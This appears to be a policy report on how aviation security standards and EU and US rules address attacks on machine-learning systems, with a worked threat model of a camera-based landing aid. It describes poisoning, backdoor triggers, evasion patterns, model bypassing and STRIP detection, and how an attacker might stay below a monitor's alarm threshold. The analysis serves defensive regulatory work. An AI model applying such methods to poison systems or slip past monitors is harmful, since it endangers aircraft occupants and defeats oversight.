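EUROCAE's *ED-204A / DO-355A* covers aircraft after approval, with guidance on operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning. An organisation that subcontracts any of this work remains responsible for the aircraft's information security. Decommissioning matters for a learned model because an attacker could practise attacks on a unit from a scrapped aircraft.

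Under AMC 20-42, the manufacturer should also provide instructions for keeping the protection effective, for example by managing the keys used in the signature check. It should also assess threats that it did not foresee at certification. If researchers publish a new way to fool a type of neural network used on the aircraft, the manufacturer may have to reopen its assessment even though nothing on the aircraft has changed.

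Operators should report security occurrences to the designer, who should consider whether somebody caused them deliberately. With a learned model, this will be difficult to judge unless the manufacturer designed the system to record the model's inputs.

In the United States, some special conditions require action by the airline, which must then run an aircraft network security programme. According to GAO's July 2026 audit, the programme includes controlling access to networks and software, assessing threats, and planning how to respond to an incident. The FAA checks the programme as part of its oversight of the fleet.

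### Newer editions of the standards

EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* replaced ED-202A in October 2024, but EASA's AMC 20-42 still names ED-202A, which dates from June 2014. A manufacturer can propose using ED-202B, because EASA accepts other methods that meet the same requirements.

ED-202B mainly improves the guidance on changes to an approved design, and adds a questionnaire for assessing how a change affects security. During the consultation, EUROCAE (2024) noted that manufacturers needed better guidance on whether a change was minor or major, and a minimum set of tasks for aircraft that regulators had certified without security requirements. Both points matter for AI because a developer may want to retrain a model several times during an aircraft's life, and many of the first learned systems will probably be added to older designs.

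A draft change to ED-203A had a target date of September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security*. ED-203A was evidently still in use in July 2026, when EUROCAE published ER-042, a companion document that answers common questions about ED-203A. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) lists ED-204A among the standards that AMC 20-42 recognises, but AMC 20-42 itself lists the older ED-204.

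### How Europe gives the standards legal weight

In Europe, a manufacturer's security obligation comes from CS 25.1319, which EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* added to the certification specifications for large aeroplanes. The manufacturer must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from unauthorised electronic interactions that could harm safety. It must show that it has identified and assessed the risks and reduced them where necessary, and it must give airlines instructions for maintaining the protection. European law does not oblige manufacturers to follow DO-326A/ED-202A.

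AMC 20-42 connects this general duty to the technical standards. "AMC" stands for "acceptable means of compliance", so a manufacturer that follows the recognised standards is using a method EASA already accepts. A manufacturer may use another method but must persuade EASA that it works.

CS 25.1319 covers only security breaches that affect the safety of the aeroplane and its operation. For example, EASA leaves the security of a device that processes passengers' credit cards to the airline and manufacturer as a business matter. A chatbot on the seat-back screen would presumably fall outside the rule for the same reason, unless it gave an attacker a way into systems that matter for safety. The specification covers only applications for approval made after it came into force, so it did not automatically reopen the approval of older aircraft.

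### Why the FAA still works design by design

The FAA found its general airworthiness rules inadequate for highly connected aircraft, and has filled the gap with special conditions since the Boeing 787. A special condition is a rule for one design, which the FAA issues when a novel or unusual feature falls outside its general rules. The cybersecurity conditions have generally required a manufacturer to do three things:

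- isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protect them against it, whether the access comes from inside or outside the aircraft
- prevent accidental or malicious changes to the systems needed for safe flight
- establish procedures that keep the protection working

In 2014 the FAA asked an advisory committee for recommendations on a general rule. In 2018 Congress directed the agency to revise its regulations so that systems used for flight guidance and control would be secure from unauthorised access. The FAA published its proposal in August 2024 and took comments until that October.

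The general rule was not final in June 2026, so the FAA had to keep issuing special conditions. On 1 June it published one for Honeywell's modification of the Boeing 757-200. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) describes another, effective on 18 June, for Honeywell's modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final version of the general rule to the White House budget office for approval, and GAO still described the rule as a proposal in mid-July.

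Separately from its cybersecurity proposal, the FAA also proposed a broader update of its rules for large aeroplanes on 26 June, partly to reduce the need for special conditions. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists changes to cabins, emergency exits, oxygen outlets and engine controls, but none to cybersecurity.

The delay probably hurts manufacturers more than passengers. The FAA intends the general rule to contain the same substantive requirements as the special conditions, and expects the main benefit to be faster and cheaper certification. Special conditions may suit early AI systems, because the FAA can write one for a feature that no general rule anticipated. A learned landing aid would probably count as novel, and the FAA could use a special condition to state whether the manufacturer must deal with printed patterns. But each new condition takes time to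 settle, and two manufacturers with similar models might receive different requirements.

### How GAO judged the FAA's process

GAO found in a July 2026 audit that the FAA's current special conditions and its proposed rule, if adopted unchanged, match all the key practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. The manufacturer defines the system, assesses the threats, chooses and installs protection, tests it and documents the results. The FAA then decides whether to approve the design, and monitoring continues in service. GAO also reports no known successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that operate an aircraft.

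The finding is good evidence that the FAA follows the accepted method, but weaker evidence that the method can deal with attacks on learned models. GAO compiled its list of key practices from DO-326A itself, NIST's general risk framework and an ASTM International standard, so the FAA was bound to do well if it followed DO-326A. The list has no separate practice for training data or evasion attacks. GAO also assessed the process as designed and did not attack a certified aircraft to test its protections.

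### Part-IS and the organisations around a model

In Europe, Part-IS covers security inside aviation organisations, including risks that product certification can do little about, such as a careless labelling firm or a stolen airline password. According to EASA, it has applied to organisations that design and produce aircraft, and to airports, since 16 October 2025 under Regulation 2022/1645. It has applied to airlines, maintenance firms and air traffic service providers, among others, since 22 February 2026 under Regulation 2023/203.

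Each organisation has to run an information security management system, which is a set of responsibilities and procedures for finding and treating risks. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) lists the main tasks, which are to identify everything exposed to security risks, including links with other organisations; detect security events and recognise those that could affect safety; report them to outside bodies where required; and keep improving the system. EASA also maps these tasks to ISO 27001, the general international standard for managing information security, so a company already certified to it has much of the structure in place.

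Part-IS differs from an ordinary corporate security programme in how it sets the acceptable level of risk. The safety team starts with a harmful outcome and gives the security team a target for how unlikely a successful attack must be, with stricter targets for worse outcomes. The security team estimates that likelihood under the current controls and reports any new hazards. The two teams repeat the exchange until the organisation meets the target. They must also consider how uncertain the estimate is, which is important for AI because nobody has much experience of attacks on learned models in aviation.

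In the earlier pump-records example, Part-IS would require the airline to consider who can edit its maintenance database and how a false entry might affect safety, but it would not specify how to find the three altered records. An organisation can have good procedures and still train a model on poisoned data, especially if its detection tools miss stealthy changes.

A firm that only labels pictures may hold no aviation approval, in which case Part-IS would not apply to it directly. The manufacturer would have to manage the risk instead, and EASA's guidance on treating risks covers the supply chain and contracted services. The manufacturer could, for example, write security checks into its contract with the labelling firm and test a sample of the labels itself.

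An organisation that poses no information-security risk to aviation safety can ask its authority for an exemption. It must support the request with a risk assessment and an overview of its computer systems. After approval, it must still maintain basic protection and watch for changes in its work that could affect the exemption. For example, a small design company that began to supply training data for a flight system would have to tell its authority, because its original assessment would no longer describe its work.

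### Air traffic systems on the ground

DO-326A/ED-202A is for aircraft and does not cover the computers in a control centre. The usual software standard for those computers is DO-278A, which sets assurance levels for ground systems much as DALs do for airborne ones. In 2024 some people in the industry claimed that DO-278A had no counterpart for security.

EUROCAE's ED-205A is a process standard for the security certification and declaration of air traffic ground systems. It is about showing that a ground system as a whole is secure, whereas DO-278A sets levels for the work that developers do on software. A supplier may therefore not find an exact security equivalent for each DO-278A level. EUROCAE also lists a specification for software assurance levels separately from its guidance on air traffic security.

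The FAA uses a different method for the ground systems it operates. Its Security Authorization Handbook follows NIST's risk management framework, which any US federal agency might use for an office network or a database. Staff rate the harm that a breach could cause, select and install controls, and assess whether they work. A responsible official then accepts the remaining risk and authorises the system, and staff continue to monitor it. If the FAA operates SMART itself, SMART should go through this process.

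GAO found that the handbook and the related monitoring plan also matched its key practices, but by February 2026 the FAA had fully achieved only three of the seven objectives for protecting its own networks and systems. It had partly achieved the other four, including keeping security controls aligned with current NIST standards. A controller-support model could therefore be covered by a sound written authorisation process and still run on a network with incomplete protection.

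### The proposed US rules for drones

In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rules would cover operators, manufacturers and providers of traffic-management data. Operators would need a cybersecurity policy and would have to review it every year. Data providers could use ISO 27001 to show compliance, and the FAA expects to accept for manufacturers a standard similar to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

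Operators would also have to report certain incidents within 96 hours of the incident, not of its discovery. An operator can meet that deadline when a drone suddenly stops obeying its controls, but may not discover a data breach in which somebody poisoned a training set until months after the deadline. The FAA took comments on cybersecurity standards for manufacturers until October 2025.

### Why a certified fix takes so long

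A cloud developer can often block an attack or return to an earlier model within hours, but a corrected AI model on an aircraft needs new approval before mechanics can install it. To get that approval, the manufacturer has to classify the change and repeat the affected safety and security assessments, because a retrained network may behave differently on inputs unrelated to the attack.

No learned model on an airliner has yet been through this process after an attack, but a recent case shows how long even a simple security fix can take. On 15 January 2025, Canada's aviation authority ordered owners of some Bombardier business jets to fit locking features to network connections to prevent unauthorized access. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), the FAA sent its own order to known US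 owners in July 2025 and extended it to everyone in February 2026, when many aircraft still lacked the locks, and the deadline was 4 September 2026. That was almost 20 months after the Canadian order.

The Bombardier fix cost about $887 for each of 1,313 aircraft, or roughly $1.2 million in total, so expense is unlikely to explain the delay. The fix involved locks, not software, but most of the delay came from issuing orders and giving owners time to comply. A new AI model would need the same steps, plus retraining and testing.

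A simple formula shows which delays matter most. If N aircraft carry a vulnerable model, approval takes A days and mechanics then update the fleet at a steady rate over M days, the total exposure is

N × (A + M/2) aircraft-days

In an invented example with 1,000 aircraft, 270 days for approval and 180 days for installation, total exposure is 360,000 aircraft-days. Halving the installation time would cut that by 45,000, while halving the approval time would cut it by 135,000. If a cloud developer fixed a model serving the same 1,000 aircraft in six hours, the exposure would be only 250 aircraft-days.

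The exposure falls much sooner if the regulator orders airlines to switch the function off in the meantime, provided the aircraft can fly safely without it.

Slow approval also has a security benefit. An attacker who takes control of a cloud developer's release system could send a harmful model to every user within hours. A tampered aircraft model would have to get through testing, signature checks and installation by mechanics, and each step gives somebody a chance to notice the change.

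## Which rules address attacks on the AI itself?

Neither Europe nor the United States has a general rule for aviation in force that specifically addresses evasion, poisoning or oracle attacks. EASA has published guidance on all three and has proposed a rule on trustworthy AI. An industry standard for learned models is due at the end of December 2026, but its first edition will not cover security.

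### Errors and attacks

In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents US manufacturers, warned that the standards then in preparation dealt with unintentional errors and ignored deliberate attacks. The warning appeared in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), written by a group from Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and GE Aerospace. Two committees were writing the main standard together, G-34 at the US engineering society SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. AIA urged both to include protection against attacks in the first edition.

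A check designed for errors can easily pass a poisoned dataset. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled runway pictures and accepts the set if no more than 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. An inspector rechecks 1,000 pictures at random, so the limit is 10 wrong labels. If an attacker has altered 250 labels, the inspector can expect to find

1,000 × 250 / 100,000 = 2.5

of them. Even with a few ordinary mistakes added, the set passes.

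The limit is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, because 250 careless labels err in different directions and largely cancel out. But the attacker's 250 labels might all shift the runway to the left when a certain marking is in view. An inspector might discover the attack by checking what the two or three bad labels have in common, but the rule only requires an error count.

AIA named four threats that existing guidance did not address:

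- data poisoning
- the introduction of bias, which skews a model's outputs without manipulating the complete model
- "model logic threat", in which an attacker extracts a deployed model and studies it in order to influence later training
- "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that stop the system from using the model at all

Bypassing is easy to overlook because the model works correctly. For example, a landing aid might switch from its neural network to a simpler program whenever the camera image is too bright. An attacker with a strong lamp could then control which of the two guides the aircraft, and testing only the neural network would not reveal the problem.

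AIA also found no standard for securing AI in ground applications and no agreed way to approve AI that takes over a task from a licensed person. Airlines trust a mechanic's judgement because the mechanic has training and a licence. If a model replaces part of that judgement, the licence doesn't cover that part, and the software may not be certified either.

Manufacturers had a commercial interest in raising the matter. AIA was concerned that without guidance they might be unable to prove that a product was secure, and regulators could not then approve it. The committees have since set up a cybersecurity subgroup, SG9. AIA's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) records this, along with AI meetings held that year by the FAA, EASA and the standards body RTCA, but concludes that "cybersecurity needs more attention".

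### EASA's three security objectives

EASA's guidance was more developed. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets three information security objectives.

1. **IS-01, identify.** For each AI-based system and its datasets, the developer identifies the security risks that could affect safety, including threats that arise from the use of machine learning.
2. **IS-02, mitigate.** The developer documents how it will deal with those risks. It adds protection specific to machine learning to the security controls already in place.
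3. **IS-03, verify.** The developer checks that the protection works and reduces the risks to an acceptable level.

Under IS-01, EASA suggests that developers consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. The table applies the objectives to a runway detector, using illustrative examples that do not come from EASA.

| Attack | Identify | Mitigate | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A pattern on the ground shifts the detected runway | Compare the result with an instrument that does not use the camera | Search for harmful patterns with full knowledge of the network, then test the worst ones in simulated approaches |
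| Poisoning | An employee of the labelling firm alters runway outlines | Have a separate team label some of the same pictures | Plant altered labels in a copy of the dataset and see whether the checks find them |
| Oracle attack | Somebody buys a used unit and queries it on a bench | Lock the unit so that it runs only when installed in an aircraft | Give testers a unit and ask them to copy the model |

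IS-01 includes datasets, which extends the assessment beyond the aircraft to places such as the labelling firm's office. EASA also wants developers to treat an oracle attack as more than trade-secret theft.

EASA describes evasion rather narrowly, as small changes in a model's input that cause large changes in its output. A printed pattern that covers a large part of the picture is not a small change, and a forged position report may not exploit any weakness in the model. A developer who treated the description as a complete definition could miss both. The general wording of IS-01 is broad enough to include them, so it is safer to treat EASA's three attacks as a minimum.

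For longer lists of threats and protections, EASA refers developers to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a December 2021 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report came out almost a year before ChatGPT, so a team building a language assistant would need a newer catalogue, such as OWASP's, for prompt injection.

### How a developer might verify a protection

EASA gives STRIP as an example of a technique for checking a model for poisoning before it enters service. STRIP looks for backdoor triggers by corrupting input images and testing how much the model's output changes.

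1. The tester makes many copies of a picture and blends each copy with a different ordinary picture.
2. The model classifies every blend, giving each possible label i a probability pᵢ.
3. The tester calculates the uncertainty of each answer, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and takes the average.

Blending makes an ordinary picture hard to recognise, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain. If four possible labels have equal probabilities, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A strong trigger survives the blending and still forces the attacker's label. If the model gives that label 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, the uncertainty is only about 0.24 bits, which is suspiciously low for a blended picture.

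STRIP can only expose a trigger that is present in the picture being tested. The developer's test pictures may not contain the trigger, so STRIP may find nothing before the model enters service. It should work better on the training pictures, because some of them must contain the trigger if the attacker used them to plant it. This doesn't help a developer who started from another company's network and never had its training data. A runway detector that outputs positions instead of labels would also need a different measure of uncertainty.

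EASA states that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of an AI application may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants developers to design systems that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

This makes IS-03 hard to satisfy permanently, so a sensible developer would record which attacks it tested and set a date to test again.

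The same Concept Paper has objectives for monitoring a system's safety in service, which could also help with security. The developer decides in advance what data to record, protects its integrity, and sets thresholds for judging whether the design assumptions still hold. However, thresholds based on totals would rarely reveal a single attack. If a camera and a satellite receiver normally disagree on 20 approaches in 10,000, and the alarm is set at 30, one attack raises the total only to 21, so somebody would have to examine the individual disagreements to find it.

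The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA can make it binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the paper's main chapter. A manufacturer may therefore have to meet these objectives before any general rule exists.

### EASA's proposed rules

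On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (DS.AI) and guidance on how to comply with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA eventually took comments until 10 March 2026.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at an AI framework for all aviation sectors, with requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. Such a framework is the long-term aim. EASA says the more immediate purpose is to respond to the EU's AI Act in the aviation domains the Act identifies, and to prepare for use in other domains later.

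The relevant part of the Act covers subjects including data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The final specifications will therefore have to take account of attacks, either through their own requirements or by relying on existing security rules.

A summary that EASA prepared for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 has four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Security is not a separate theme, but it comes up in the questions EASA suggests regulators ask, such as how developers protected their datasets and how they would detect cyber threats and misuse after deployment. Spreading security across several themes may do no harm if the same people read all the answers, but if separate teams handle data quality, cybersecurity and operations, each may assume that another has dealt with data poisoning.

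EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper until 12 August 2026. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which developers represent knowledge as explicit facts and rules. An attacker can poison a system trained by reinforcement learning by altering the simulator or the reward, without changing any labels, and could corrupt a symbolic system by altering one rule. The proposed issue also covers operations with no human user present, so there is one fewer person who might notice an attack.

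EASA had planned further proposals for 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the following timetable for the AI work.

| Proposal | Planned consultation | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| General AI specifications and guidance (NPA 2025-07) | Late 2025 | 2027 |
| Changes to rules in the domains named by the AI Act | First quarter of 2026 | 2027 |
| Changes to rules in other aviation domains | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2028 |

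The second proposal was due by the end of March. It was not on EASA's consultation list in late July, and the September summary still mentioned only NPA 2025-07, so the proposal was at least five months late. The delay matters because general specifications have little practical effect until the rules for each domain establish who must follow them and when.

The planned changes may also affect Part-IS. EASA's terms of reference and the 2026 plan both list the Part-IS regulation for airlines and maintenance firms among those affected. The 2026 plan omits the Part-IS regulation for design and production organisations, which are the most likely to train an airborne model. EASA could still set requirements for these organisations through the general design rules, which are on the list.

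### The industry standard and its separate security report

The standard that AIA was concerned about is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It describes how to develop a learned system and produce evidence that it is fit for its intended function. The draft covers only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. It applies up to DAL C, the level for software whose failure could have a major effect but not a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not cover information security.

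The limit to offline learning improves security because bad inputs in flight cannot gradually corrupt a frozen model. But together the limits probably exclude many of the systems for which an attack would matter most, though the final decision depends on each system's design and use.

| System | Within the limits on training? | Within the limit of DAL C? |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detector that only advises the crew | Yes, if the developer freezes it after training | Only if its worst failure is no more than major |
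| Neural network that replaces a collision-avoidance table | Yes, since it learns from the table's known answers | Probably not, as a wrong instruction could lead to a collision |
| Drone that learned by trial and reward to avoid obstacles | No | Depends on the drone and where it flies |
| Language assistant in the cockpit | Probably not, as most of its training uses unlabelled text | Depends on what the crew uses it for |

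Starting with lower-risk systems is defensible because it gives engineers experience before they rely on a model to prevent a fatal accident. AIA recommended it, as did EASA and the FAA in their AI roadmaps. But a manufacturer of a more critical system will have to agree on its own method with the regulator, for security as well as for learning assurance.

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European committee's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft in early December 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December. A separate report assessing information-security concerns for AI-based systems has the same target date. Reports on reinforcement learning, use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

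AIA wanted protection in the first edition of the standard. A separate report is a weaker result because EUROCAE uses reports to analyse a subject and standards to set out what a developer has to do. A manufacturer may learn a great deal from an assessment of security concerns, but the assessment contains no requirements that the manufacturer can show a regulator it has met.

There are good reasons to keep security out of ED-324. Aviation already has a security process in DO-326A and its companion documents, and adding a second one could create contradictions. Attack methods also change faster than committees can revise a standard. Including security might have delayed ED-324, which was still unfinished six years after the committee published its first statement of concerns about AI in December 2020.

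The separation works only if something connects the two processes. In the earlier label check, a team following ED-324 might count the wrong labels and find them within tolerance. A team following DO-326A would focus on unauthorised access to the aircraft and might never look at the labels. EASA's IS-01 could connect the two, because it requires a security assessment of the datasets as well as the system. Where no regulator applies IS-01, a manufacturer would have to make the connection itself.

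The United States has no published equivalent to IS-01. According to AIA, the FAA's draft AI roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity in early 2024. In its 2025 report, AIA expected the FAA's general rule on aircraft cybersecurity in the second half of 2026, with guidance based on existing industry standards. Since AIA considers those standards insufficient for attacks on learned models, the rule is unlikely to address such attacks adequately.

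### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. For most such systems, the company that supplies the AI must meet them directly, but the requirements apply indirectly to aviation products.

1. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the law that establishes EASA and the framework for aviation safety in the EU.
2. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. The original amendment concerns airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.
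3. EASA drafts the aviation rules and guidance, beginning with NPA 2025-07.
4. The manufacturer or air traffic service provider follows the resulting aviation rules.

The requirement therefore binds the rule-maker and applies to the maker of a landing aid only through aviation law. The phrase "take into account" also lets the rule-maker adapt the requirement. Working through aviation law avoids two sets of approvals for one aircraft, but EASA's delays postpone the Act's practical effect.

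The indirect route applies only to aviation products. An airline that uses AI to screen job applicants can fall directly under the Act's high-risk rules. The Act also directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattack. If an airline builds a maintenance assistant on such a model, this requirement may protect the underlying model from theft or tampering at the developer's premises, but it does not protect the assistant from a false entry in a technical log.

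Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- poisoned training data
- poisoned ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make a model fail, including evasion
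- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15's wording could settle whether manufacturers must assess the threat of a printed pattern beside a runway, which the aircraft security standards leave unclear. Article 15 treats the pattern as an input designed to make the model fail, even if no one gained access to the aircraft. If EASA carries that approach into the aviation rules, manufacturers will find it much harder to leave physical evasion attacks like this one out of their assessments.

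It is unclear whether Article 15 covers attacks by insiders. An employee of a labelling firm, for example, has permission to edit labels and is arguably not an unauthorised third party. The article's separate reference to poisoned data suggests that suppliers should guard against insiders too, but aviation rules could remove the doubt by requiring this explicitly.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. IntuitionLabs, a software company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Annex I includes aviation. Most of the Act's other rules applied from 2 August 2026.

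The postponement changes little immediately for an aircraft manufacturer, because Article 15 would not have applied to it directly and its existing duties under aviation security rules continue. The delay mainly reduces the pressure on EASA, which planned before the Omnibus to finish the first two parts of its AI work in 2027. The agency could now be several months late and still finish before August 2028.

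### General security standards for AI

Developers outside aviation can use several standards that apply to AI in any industry. These standards differ mainly in what a company can prove by following them.

ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from Europe's telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The requirements are concrete enough for an airline to put into a contract. For example, the airline could require a supplier to keep track of its models and data, protect them from tampering and dispose of them securely. Secure disposal would help keep a scrapped unit out of an attacker's hands.

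The draft standard prEN 18282 is more closely tied to the AI Act. Its July 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. If the Commission formally recognises the finished standard, a company that follows it can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements of Article 15. An aircraft manufacturer would not gain that legal benefit, since Article 15 does not apply directly to its product. EASA could still adopt the same technical measures, so suppliers would not have to prove similar things in two different ways.

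ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, supervise suppliers and keep improving. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. A certificate is some evidence that a supplier takes these tasks seriously, but it does not prove that a particular model can withstand an attack.

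In the earlier pump example, an intruder changed three maintenance records and delayed a warning. ISO/IEC 42001 would make someone responsible for the quality of the records. ETSI's standard would lead the airline to protect them and keep a history of changes, which might expose the three edits. Neither standard covers how late a pump warning can safely be, so the airline would also need an aviation safety assessment. The general standards are therefore most useful for suppliers and office tools, and as a source of controls that aviation engineers can match to the possible harm.

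### Which attacks are covered

The table compares four texts. "Covered" means the text names the attack or clearly includes it. "Partly" means the text covers only some forms of the attack, or covers it only through a general duty. The entries on poisoning, oracle attacks and bypassing in the first column follow AIA's assessment. The other entries are interpretations of the texts' scope.

The table omits Part-IS because it does not name particular attacks on AI and would be marked "partly" in every row. Small aircraft may have less protection than the table suggests. AIA's 2025 report describes planned European guidance under which cyber threats need not be considered as a cause of malfunction in the lightest class of aeroplane when flown only in visual conditions.

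| Attack | Aircraft security standards (DO-326A and companions) | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | ED-324, draft first edition | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with a printed pattern | Partly, as it may count as a physical attack | Covered | Missing, though robustness tests may help | Covered |
| Spoofed radio signal | Partly, as jamming is excluded | Partly, through existing security guidance | Missing | Partly |
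| Poisoned training data | Missing | Covered | Missing, though data checks may help | Covered |
| Model file altered before installation | Covered | Covered, through existing security guidance | Missing | Covered |
| Oracle attack or copying | Missing | Covered | Missing | Covered |
| Model bypassing | Missing | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Prompt injection | Partly, for systems on board | Partly | Missing | Partly |
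| Legal force in December 2026 | Regulators accept them for certification | Guidance, unless a special condition makes it binding | None | Reaches aviation products only through future aviation rules |

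## How does the threat model change when an image network moves from a photo app to a landing aid?

A network that finds objects in pictures and marks their positions can serve both a public photo-search service and a landing aid. In the photo-search service, a user uploads a picture, the network picks out the main object, and the service returns similar pictures. For the landing aid, the developer trains the same network further on runway pictures. The network then marks the runway's corners, and an ordinary program turns them into guidance for the autopilot while two pilots supervise.

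### One network, two threat models

The entries below are illustrative.

| | Photo-search service | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Users' private pictures, the model, useful search results | Correct guidance, the aircraft and the people in it |
| Attacker's aim | Get a banned picture past the filter, promote a product, copy the model, or trace a person from a photograph | Steer the aircraft off the centreline, or force repeated go-arounds |
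| Access | Anyone with an account | The ground near the approach path, or the supply chain |
| Number of tries | Thousands a day, each with an answer | Few new designs, with no direct answer |
| Input route | An uploaded file, which the attacker can edit pixel by pixel | Light from a real scene, through a camera the attacker cannot touch |
| Worst outcome | Serious harm to individuals, for example if a stalker finds a victim's home | Loss of the aircraft |
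| Time to detect | Days may be acceptable | Seconds |
| Fallback | Switch off picture search and offer text search | Another instrument, the crew's own view, or a go-around |
| Time to repair | Hours or days | Months, including approval and installation |

An attacker learns less from 500 landings than from 500 uploads to a photo app. The app returns an answer to every upload, which the attacker can use to improve the next one. Every aircraft that lands passes a printed pattern placed beside the runway, but the attacker cannot see the network's output and has to guess it from the aircraft's path, which the autopilot and pilots keep correcting.

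Habler and colleagues divide an attacker's capabilities into access, position, knowledge and materials. Attacking the photo service takes mostly knowledge, while attacking the landing aid also takes a suitable position and a large enough pattern. Knowledge may be the easiest of these to get. Paul, Prince and colleagues used a public dataset and a public network in their study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), so anyone could rehearse an attack on that network at home. A manufacturer can keep its own data private, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that many studies of camera-based landing rely on proprietary data. Keeping data private hinders attackers, but also outside researchers who might find the weaknesses first.

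### The last 14 seconds

Suppose an aircraft is on the centreline, 1,000 metres from its touchdown point, flying at 70 metres a second and descending at three degrees. An attack makes the runway appear 0.5 degrees to the left, and the autopilot turns towards the false position and flies straight.

sideways error at touchdown = 1,000 × tan 0.5° ≈ 8.7 metres

time left = 1,000 / 70 ≈ 14 seconds

At 70 metres per second, an aircraft travels 210 metres along the approach in the 3 seconds a monitor needs to confirm a fault. If the crew then takes 4 seconds to decide on a go-around and apply power, the aircraft travels another 280 metres.

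| Event | Time since the attack began | Distance to touchdown | Height | Distance from centreline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 0 | 1,000 metres | 52 metres | 0 |
| Monitor raises the alarm | 3 seconds | 790 metres | 41 metres | 1.8 metres |
| Crew applies power | 7 seconds | 510 metres | 27 metres | 4.3 metres |
| Touchdown if nobody acts | 14 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8.7 metres |

An error of 8.7 metres would not by itself put this aircraft off a wide runway. If its wheels are 4 metres either side of its middle, the outer wheel lands 12.7 metres from the runway centreline. That is almost 10 metres inside the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway, but only 2.3 metres inside the edge of a 30-metre-wide one. An error of 1.5 degrees would put the aircraft 26 metres to the side, off either runway.

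The crew may not need the monitor, because at 52 metres (about 170 feet) the aircraft is already below the height at which pilots making a Category I approach must be able to see the runway. The danger is much greater if the manufacturer intends the aid for thicker fog or for an aircraft with no pilot.

### Adding a second sensor

A landing aid can check the camera's result against sources that do not use light. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design in which the aircraft compares the camera's estimate with the instrument landing signal and with a position from satellites and inertial sensors. A conventional program also tracks the runway's corners from picture to picture, and a health monitor checks whether the runway is the expected one.

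In the example, the attacker has to keep the false touchdown point 8.7 metres to one side. The angle between the true and false points grows as the aircraft approaches, so the two sensors increasingly disagree:

disagreement = arctan (8.7 / distance to touchdown)

This angle is 0.5 degrees at 1,000 metres from touchdown, 1 degree at 500 metres and 5 degrees at 100 metres. If the alarm threshold is 0.4 degrees, the monitor starts its 3-second count at 1,000 metres and raises the alarm at 790 metres. If the threshold is 1 degree, it starts counting at 500 metres and raises the alarm at 290 metres, about 4 seconds before touchdown. The looser threshold delays the alarm by 500 metres, more than twice the distance the aircraft covers during the 3-second count.

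The threshold limits the error an attacker can cause while staying just below it, as the altitude alarm does for gradual radio attacks. If the second sensor is right, a threshold of 0.4 degrees limits the undetected error to 3.5 metres at 500 metres from touchdown and 0.7 metres at 100 metres.

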